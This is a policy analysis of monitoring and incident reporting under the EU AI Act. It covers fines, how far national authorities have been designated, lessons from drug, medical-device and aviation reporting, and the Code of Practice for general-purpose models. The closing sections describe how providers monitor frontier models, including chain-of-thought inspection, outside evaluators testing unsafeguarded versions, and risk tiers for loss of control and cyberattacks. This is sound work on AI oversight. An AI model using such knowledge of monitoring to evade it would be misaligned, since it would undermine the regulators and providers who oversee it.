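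Before deciding that a company has infringed the Act, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file, within limits. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties. Article 99 doesn't require national authorities to publish theirs, only to report their fines to the Commission each year. Over time, the published commitments could become a useful guide to good monitoring.

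### Fines for failing to monitor or report

Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties it lists, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers to an authority. The maximum is the higher figure for a large company and the lower one for a small or medium-sized firm. At the 3% level, a company with a turnover of €50 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while a small firm with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000.

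Articles 72 and 73 are not in Article 99(4)'s list of duties that carry the 3% fine, but the list covers monitoring indirectly. It includes providers' obligations under Article 16, one of which is to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. That system must provide for "the setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of post-market monitoring in accordance with Article 72. A provider that never monitors its product, or that has a plan and ignores it, therefore breaches a duty on the list.

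This route works less well for incident reports, because Article 17 requires only procedures for reporting them. A provider with no procedure breaches Article 17, but one that has a good procedure and conceals a particular death could argue that its quality system was in order and that it broke only Article 73. The authority might instead rely on Article 20, which is also among the Article 16 obligations and requires a provider to inform the authorities once it learns that its system presents a risk. The authority would then have to prove that the provider knew of the risk, not merely of the incident.

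Otherwise the penalty depends on national law. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73, but they can choose among fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. Failing to report the same incident could lead to a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

For systems that the AI Office supervises, Article 75c(4) allows the Office to impose the 3% fine for a breach of any applicable provision, expressly including those that Article 99(4) does not list.

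| Breach by a large provider | Under a national authority | Under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| No working monitoring system | Up to €15 million or 3%, through Articles 16 and 17 | Up to €15 million or 3%, directly |
| One serious incident not reported, despite good procedures | Penalty under national law, unless the provider also breached a listed duty | Up to €15 million or 3%, directly |
| Misleading answer to a request | Up to €7.5 million or 1% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |

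The list also includes deployers' duties under Article 26. An employer that deploys a system and hides a serious incident from the authorities therefore risks the 3% fine, while the provider that hides the same incident may face only the penalty set by national law. This looks like a drafting oversight, since the provider has the main reporting duty and usually knows more. Member states can correct it by setting the same maximum fine for breaches of Article 73 in their own laws.

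The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty on a company that refuses to cooperate or to carry out an order. The limit is clumsily worded, but is most naturally read as 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, the penalty could be up to €10 million a day.

When setting a fine, authorities must consider how many people the infringement affected, how well the company cooperated and whether it reported the infringement itself. This gives a provider some reason to report discrimination even though the report may serve as evidence against it.

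### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their progress, found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. Ten months after it, many still were. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the designations, counted as follows on 17 June 2026, the latest full count available:

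| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated | 9: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority appointed | 12, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden |
| No authority designated | 6: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

All 27 member states had identified their fundamental rights bodies, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Of the four countries in the CV tool example, only Italy had both authorities in place. Belgium, which would have to lead the case, and Austria, where the provider is based, had neither. The rules for such tools do not apply until December 2027, but an authority needs time to hire staff. National authorities have also had other parts of the Act to enforce since August 2026,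 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate an authority.

The law firm CMS, by contrast, reports in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the member states met the deadline and that the EU's published list contains about 2,000 authorities. The two counts probably measure different things. The Future of Life Institute counts countries that have formally assigned the AI Act's tasks, while a list that long must consist largely of existing inspectorates for toys, lifts and other goods, some of which may never have examined an AI system.

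The countries that are ready have chosen different designs. Cyprus gave every role to its communications regulator, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development, who may struggle to show the independence that Article 70 requires in a case involving a successful Hungarian company.

### Staff and budgets

There appear to be no comparable public figures for the staff or budgets of national authorities. Article 70 requires member states to provide enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and to report on these resources to the Commission every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, but neither has to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many AI specialists a newly designated authority has.

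More is known about the AI Office's staffing. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few days before enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the responsible unit at 36 people. That unit deals with the most advanced models, so little can be inferred from its size about who will examine recruitment tools or read incident reports from 2027.

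New posts should help. The AI Office plans to add 53 staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but it is unclear whether they are part of the 53. Eight think tanks asked in an open letter for an enforcement staff of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

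Finding suitable people may be harder than creating the posts, because candidates must hold EU citizenship and be willing to move to Brussels. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* contrasts the AI Office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and had no comparable law to enforce.

There also appears to be no public, separate budget for the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. Article 64 requires "adequate resources" but subjects them to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The more specific call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise is only in a recital, which is not binding.

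### Central or national supervision

The European Parliament and Council cite the need for coherence and the reach of the systems concerned to justify the AI Office's exclusive role. The Commission already supervises the general-purpose models, so it would make little sense for 27 countries to examine products built on them without direct access to the same information. CMS adds that some 2,000 authorities may each interpret the Act differently, and that a single regulator would be easier. A central decision can also be faster. In the Belgian case, a disputed ban could take six months to reach the other countries, while the AI Office could order a correction for the whole EU at once.

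Specialised knowledge is the best reason to keep some supervision national. Financial supervisors already know how banks lend, and lift inspectors know how lifts fail. CMS accepts that a single regulator is not possible for a technology used in so many fields. The legislators accepted this too when they left financial, infrastructure and product systems to national authorities. National authorities can also read CVs and complaints in the local language and work with nearby equality bodies.

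Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. In the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted the AI Office to promote innovation and competitiveness while enforcing the Act, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Uuk relays a *New York Times* report that concerns about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation and that limits on staff and money hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

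Central supervision is still the better choice for a model developer's own products, because few national authorities could examine the underlying model and most were not fully in place in June 2026. Giving the AI Office exclusive power over these products is harder to defend. If Belgium delays action against an Austrian provider, France can still ban the tool on its own territory. No national authority can step in this way when the AI Office delays action against a model developer, and one that asks the office to act may wait four months to learn whether it will. The legislators could have kept the AI Office in charge and still let national authorities impose temporary emergency bans, subject to its review.

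## What older monitoring regimes and AI incident records show

Nobody has yet had to run a monitoring system under Article 72, so the best available test of the design is the record of similar schemes. The AI Act's drafters borrowed from medical-device law. Medicines regulators have decades of data on how often people report harm, and aviation authorities collect near misses as well as accidents. Their experience suggests that monitoring works better when some of the data come from outside the company, authorities know how much a product is used, people can safely report mistakes, and somebody acts on the reports, though the evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

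The question matters to any country considering copying the EU. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the EU's approach owes much of its prestige to the belief that it protects fundamental rights. They think its superiority still has to be demonstrated through evidence and argument.

### What the AI Act took from medical-device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to gather data on a device "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. Article 72 of the AI Act uses the same words. Device law divides this monitoring into a plan, periodic reports, vigilance and trend reporting. Vigilance means reporting serious incidents and the corrections that follow. Trend reporting means telling the authorities when non-serious incidents or expected side effects become significantly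 more frequent or severe and could upset the balance of benefits and risks.

| Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017 | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Monitoring plan with prescribed contents, including indicators and threshold values | Monitoring plan, with contents left to the provider and a voluntary template |
| Periodic safety report on medium- and high-risk devices, every one or two years, with sales figures and an estimate of use | No equivalent |
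| Serious incidents include events that *might have led* to serious harm | Only events that led to harm |
| Reports within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for a serious public health threat | Reports within 15, 10 or 2 days, for similar categories |
| Trend reports | No equivalent |
| Safety notices to users, which authorities publish | The provider informs distributors and deployers, but nobody has to publish anything |

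The AI Act's largest omission is the periodic report. A device manufacturer must report complaints alongside the number of devices sold and an estimate of how many people use them, so an authority can calculate a rate. An AI provider may have the same figures, but it does not have to send them to anyone until an authority asks.

Trend reporting would have suited the CV-screening tool. When its shortlisting rate for women fell, no single rejection was serious, but the overall fall was too large to be due to chance. A device manufacturer with a comparable rise in minor errors would have to consider a trend report, whereas the CV tool's provider has no comparable duty.

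The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but the legislators dropped those words, so near misses in credit scoring or emergency dispatch are not reportable. A near miss in medical AI, such as software overlooking a tumour that a radiologist then catches, may still be reportable because Article 73 leaves most harm from medical AI to device law.

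Device law has been only partly put into practice. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that searching several regulators' records for AI devices was highly burdensome. Terms and device names differed between databases, and the standard nomenclature had no code for AI. The EU's own device database, EUDAMED, still lacked its module for incident reports.

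### The PIP breast implants

The 2017 regulation was partly a response to a fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants with the CE marking. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. About 300,000 women in some 65 countries received PIP implants.

A German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company regularly during those years. It announced its visits and concentrated on the quality system and its paperwork, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The warning came from French surgeons, who noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines agency found the unapproved gel at the factory and stopped sales. A French court convicted the company's founder of aggravated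 fraud in 2013.

PIP, the French breast implant maker, already had a duty to report incidents, and an outside body checked its quality system. Both safeguards depended on information the company controlled. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German patient's case that the old medical device law did not generally require certification bodies to make unannounced visits or test products. They had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The new medical device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of samples.

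Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves, so they will not even have an outside auditor like the one PIP deceived. Authorities could compensate with undercover tests, but they have to choose to run them.

Outright fraud is rare, and a company can neglect a problem without lying to anyone. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how this happens. A vendor decides how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor. The vendor's expected penalty is the size of the penalty, times the probability of harm, times the vendor's exposure to detection. That exposure is the chance that evidence from the vendor and the customer reveals the harm, plus whatever independent audits add. Extra documentation raises the chance of detection and wins no further sales, so the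 vendor produces only the required minimum. A customer that cannot easily switch to a competitor gains little from finding faults, so it monitors little, and the vendor has less reason to prevent them.

In their numerical example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The zero depends on an extreme assumption about audits. With a tenth of that audit exposure and high switching costs, the model's equations give about 28%, roughly the same as easier switching alone.

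This is theory without data, and PIP is only one case, though an informative one. Together they make it plausible that independent evidence changes what companies do, but a legislator could not use them to estimate how large the effect would be.

### How much harm goes unreported

Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report suspected side effects of a medicine to a national database. Researchers measure what such a database misses by monitoring a group of patients intensively, counting their reactions and checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure was between 82% and 98%.

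In the median study, about one in 17 reactions was reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from one in 6 to one in 50. If a news story led people to report 12% of reactions instead of 6%, reports would double even if the number of reactions stayed the same.

Under-reporting is only a little lower for serious harm. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. The review is old and its studies used very different methods, but nearly all of them found under-reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

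Surveys about medical devices suggest a similar gap. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled answers from several thousand health professionals. About 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so their ratio is only a rough estimate.

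Even the reports that arrive are often incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that the Canadian and American databases contained 30% of the relevant information, the British one 40% and the Danish one 51%, although the researchers could not check the same fields in every database. It also cites an American study in which 41% of manufacturers' reports included all four basic items, compared with 86% of reports sent in directly by patients and health professionals. Complaints under the AI Act could supply similar first-hand accounts, provided people know an AI system was involved.

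Most of the drug figures concern people who may choose whether to report. The AI Act imposes a duty, and so does American device law, which gives manufacturers 30 days to inform the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million manufacturers' reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022:

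- 71% arrived on time.
- 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event.
- 9.1% took longer than 180 days.
- 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

The late reports covered 1,004 deaths. Among reports with usable dates, manufacturers sent 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

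So a legal deadline gets most reports in on time once a manufacturer knows of an event. The study could not count events that manufacturers never learned of, which are the main problem in the drug studies. Article 73 can also miss events that never reach the provider. There is therefore a strong case for collecting routine data automatically under the AI Act, without waiting for anyone to decide to report.

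### AI devices in the FDA's database

MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, contains few reports about stand-alone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports under product codes for such software between 2015 and 2019, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. The count leaves out software built into machines. The low number may reflect few harms, few users or few people who suspected the software, and the database does not show which.

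Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on AI devices more closely. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. That does not make them the worst products. They may have more users, or more conscientious manufacturers. (The paper also puts the share of fewer than five devices above 98%, but its own table, in which the four largest product codes make up 82%, does not seem to support this.)

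Much of the basic information was missing, and more often than for devices in general:

| Missing item | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The first row is especially unhelpful for AI, because a program that works well in one hospital may fail in another.

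The FDA's categories of malfunction, injury and death also fitted the events badly. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in the reports indicates that the device caused either. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer filed an injury report, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst and not the software. A monitoring platform's failure to send emergency alerts to the right people appears only twice in the sample, although another such failure could kill someone.

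Some faults can be seen only across many patients. Suppose, as Babic and colleagues do, that a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program may be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. A report on a single patient would not reveal this, just as a report on one rejected job applicant would not reveal a similar fault in a hiring program. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

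Article 72 of the AI Act avoids part of this problem because it requires providers to collect performance data, not only records of events. But the provider keeps the data, and what the authority receives without asking is mostly Article 73 incident reports, which have the same limits as the American reports.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested whether published warnings are associated with recalls. They searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, after a median of 458 days on the market. The search found no MAUDE report or European notice for 22 of the 43.

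Some of those gaps may come from the search, which matched device and manufacturer names. Warnings were still associated with recalls. Manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%), compared with 22 of the 826 without one (2.7%). It is less clear whether the warnings led to the recalls, because a company that recalls a device usually issues a notice about it, so some warnings probably came after the decision.

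### What databases of AI incidents can measure

Outside medicine, most of the evidence comes from public collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose volunteers and editors gather mainly press reports. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the database to examine whether incidents show any trace of the monitoring called for by the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

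They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of AI systems in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They then used automated coding to search the texts and metadata for keywords and other signs of compliance with nine provisions. For each provision that applied, this classified the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or having insufficient evidence.

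Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% were coded as showing no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Companies detected only 24 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Of the 24 that companies detected, 87.5% were coded as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others.

These numbers do not show that 77.1% of providers broke the law. The high-risk rules had no practical effect during the period, and the percentage covers all 480 incidents, including those that Article 72 could never cover. A newspaper may also omit monitoring that took place. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that public databases probably miss problems that companies find and fix internally, and they recommend checking the automated coding against expert judgment.

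The contrast between 87.5% and 5.3% is also weak evidence about whether monitoring improves a company's conduct, because the coding treated how an incident came to light as one sign of Article 72 monitoring. This made incidents that companies detected themselves more likely to count as compliant. The finding that outsiders revealed 95% of the incidents that became public is more robust.

Other studies show that the public record of AI incidents is incomplete. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AI Incident Database's entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents to American company filings, found that incident databases over-represent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that repairs, retraining and changes to monitoring are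 mostly recorded only in internal documents.

AI incident databases largely lack the technical details that an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the main databases contain no activity logs, system details or information about the tools an AI agent could use. A newer collection devoted to agents, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), lists tool access as "unknown" in all 487 records.

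Mandatory reports should be more informative if authorities ask the right questions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no consensus on how much technical information a report should contain. The Commission's draft form has open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for the final report. Such questions may produce uninformative answers unless the form gives guidance or a formal investigation follows.

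Press-based records are also slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, which had generated 565 media reports, and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late discoveries can inflate a mean, and crashes are easier to notice than biased shortlists, so the figure may not apply to recruitment. Still, it is more than eleven times the AI Act's general limit of 15 days.

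Counting incidents cannot show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose a tool makes 100 harmful errors in a million uses, and 5% of those errors, or five, are recorded in a database. The next year, use triples, the error rate halves, and press interest doubles the share of errors recorded to 10%. The tool now makes 150 errors in three million uses, and 15 of them are recorded. The number of records has tripled even though each use is half as risky.

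Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how misleading incident counts can be. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the number of harmful conversations behind these entries rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Several of the 2025 entries described many cases at once, and one drew on user figures that OpenAI had published. The jump therefore reflects a change in what people disclosed at least as much as a change in the chatbots.

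Self-driving cars are a rare case where incident records can be compared with the amount of use, because California requires test operators to report both collisions and miles driven. For the CV tool, the equivalent denominator would be the number of applications processed, which the provider could easily collect. The case for collecting such denominators is the strongest of all, and it rests on arithmetic more than on experiments, because nobody can calculate an incident rate without one.

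### Near misses in aviation

A 2014 EU regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report events that endangered an aircraft, or could have if left uncorrected. They normally have 72 hours to report, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The employer must also analyse what happened. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites this regulation as a model for exchanging safety information, though it warns that AI changes faster than aircraft.

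Employers may not punish employees for mistakes they report themselves, unless the employees acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. The United States goes further in separating the collection of reports from enforcement. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots can therefore report to a body that has no power to take away their licences. According to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), the protection covers near misses but not gross negligence.

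*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents, with AI incident databases, which have no investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis for the AI Act to follow aviation's example by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation bodies.

The medical AI field lacks a strong habit of reporting near misses. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Near misses normally outnumber injuries, so most of them probably went unreported.

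The aviation rules would need care to copy because they mainly protect individuals, while under Article 73 the reporter is usually a company that may face a fine. Full immunity would let a careless provider escape punishment by reporting its own negligence. A narrower rule could protect the employee who reports and bar authorities from fining a company based solely on a near miss it disclosed voluntarily, while leaving victims free to sue. Existing whistleblower protection would not reliably cover such reports, since a near miss need not involve any breach.

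Commercial aviation has become far safer, and *From Incidents to Insights* credits shared incident databases with much of the progress. But engines, cockpit instruments, training and traffic control also improved, and there is no similar airline industry without protected reporting for comparison, so the evidence that such reporting made flying safer is only suggestive. Protected reporting also works only if people notice the problem. Crews usually know when two aircraft have come too close, but a recruiter who sees a plausible shortlist from an AI system has no similar sign that something went wrong.

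### From a report to a withdrawal

Good reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. They found that faster first reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. The median time from the first published report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and three years for drugs launched after 1960.

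For 71% of the 462 withdrawn drugs, the best evidence behind the withdrawal was individual case reports rather than a controlled study. Imperfect reports can therefore be enough to remove a product, though removal often takes years. Withdrawal in one country also often didn't lead to withdrawal elsewhere, with 179 of the drugs withdrawn in only one country and 43 withdrawn worldwide.

Some of the delay was surely reasonable, because a first report is often ambiguous and a useful drug may deserve to stay on sale while researchers investigate. The sample supports the need for an active authority, but it contains only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it cannot show how often regulators ignored a real danger altogether or how much harm faster action would have prevented.

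The AI Act improves on this record in one respect: an unopposed national ban extends to the whole EU. The deadline for responding to an incident report will help less if the authority lacks the staff to investigate. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late American device reports, and the researchers thought more active enforcement by the FDA could deter such delays, according to MedTech Dive. A small AI authority could look for a similar concentration by comparing its incident reports with each provider's number of users, and start with large providers that report almost nothing.

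## How the EU extended monitoring to the most capable general-purpose models

Medicines, medical devices and aircraft have a known use, so an authority knows roughly what to look for when one causes harm. But a single general-purpose model may rank job applicants, write software and answer medical questions, and its developer may never learn of most of its uses.

Article 72 covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not apply to a general-purpose model on its own. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The developer of the model behind a CV-screening tool has no duty under Article 72 unless it also supplies a high-risk system. The article also does not cover an ordinary coding assistant built on the same model.

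The legislators therefore wrote separate rules for models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack (Georgetown University's CSET, 2025). These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

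### How a model acquires systemic-risk status

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on those models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each unit of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion units would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would exceed it.

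The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It bases this decision on criteria such as the model's test results, autonomy and number of users.

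Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so the Commission will have to rely more on designation or change the threshold.

### What providers watch after release

The term "post-market monitoring" appears in a recital but not in Article 55. The practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the code's safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

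Measure 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to monitor a model from when it is placed on the market until it is retired. They must gather information about what the model can do, what it tends to do, what tools and access it has, and what effects it causes. This is to determine whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether the provider's report to the AI Office needs an update. Signatories must also make their best efforts to collect evidence on when they will have a more dangerous model.

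The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must "take into account" but need not use:

- Users and outsiders can send feedback, report incidents (anonymously if they wish) and earn rewards for finding faults.
- The provider can run public evaluations, talk regularly with affected groups and support independent research.
- It can search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.
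- It can log and analyse inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and record breaches of its terms of use.
- It can examine what outsiders cannot see, such as a hidden chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer.

A provider that runs its own chatbot must also monitor the model in that chatbot. This gives large developers a source of data that the supplier of a downloadable CV tool lacks. But developers see much less of a model that customers run on their own computers, and some of the most dangerous users will avoid any service that keeps logs.

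### Free access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate access, free of charge. The evaluators must be able to test the most capable version on the market, read its chain of thought if it has one, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. They need that last version because, when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they cannot tell whether it could help if someone removed the safeguards.

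A signatory must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators legally or technically, for instance by suing them or closing their accounts, as long as they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. To keep this protection, evaluators must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

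Two limits weaken this protection. It covers only evaluators the provider has selected, not researchers it turns down. A signatory also need not offer access to a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before July 2025, even one that never went through the Code's full assessment, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

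### When new evidence should change a decision

Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines risk tiers in advance. For the Code's four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.

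Suppose a provider sets its highest cyber tier at success in 50% of 100 network intrusion tasks, with a margin of ten percentage points, which makes its working limit 40%. Its model scores 34% before release. Two months later, an outside evaluator connects the unchanged model to better software tools and measures 44%, which is above the working limit.

The standard error of a 44% score on 100 tasks is √(0.44 × 0.56/100), or about five points, so the true rate could still be below 40%. The provider should run more tasks, but waiting for certainty before acting would be unwise, since the margin exists for such cases.

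Measure 4.2 allows the provider to proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the provider must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, and repeat the assessment. In the example, the provider might limit the new tools to vetted customers and test whether the restriction works.

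It must also update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the release to the AI Office. Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the provider has reasonable grounds to think events have materially undermined the justification. New tools, new kinds of use, serious incidents and near misses can provide such grounds. If the provider plans a change that requires an update, it must finish the update and the underlying assessment before releasing the change.

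Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it at the top of their range within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe. Providers must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if the Office has an interim report and accepts that the provider is acting in good faith.

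### Incidents involving a model

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents over the model's entire lifecycle, a longer period than Measure 3.5 covers. Signatories must search media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies where they can report problems.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
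| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which is clearer than the wording of Article 73. They also apply if the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years.

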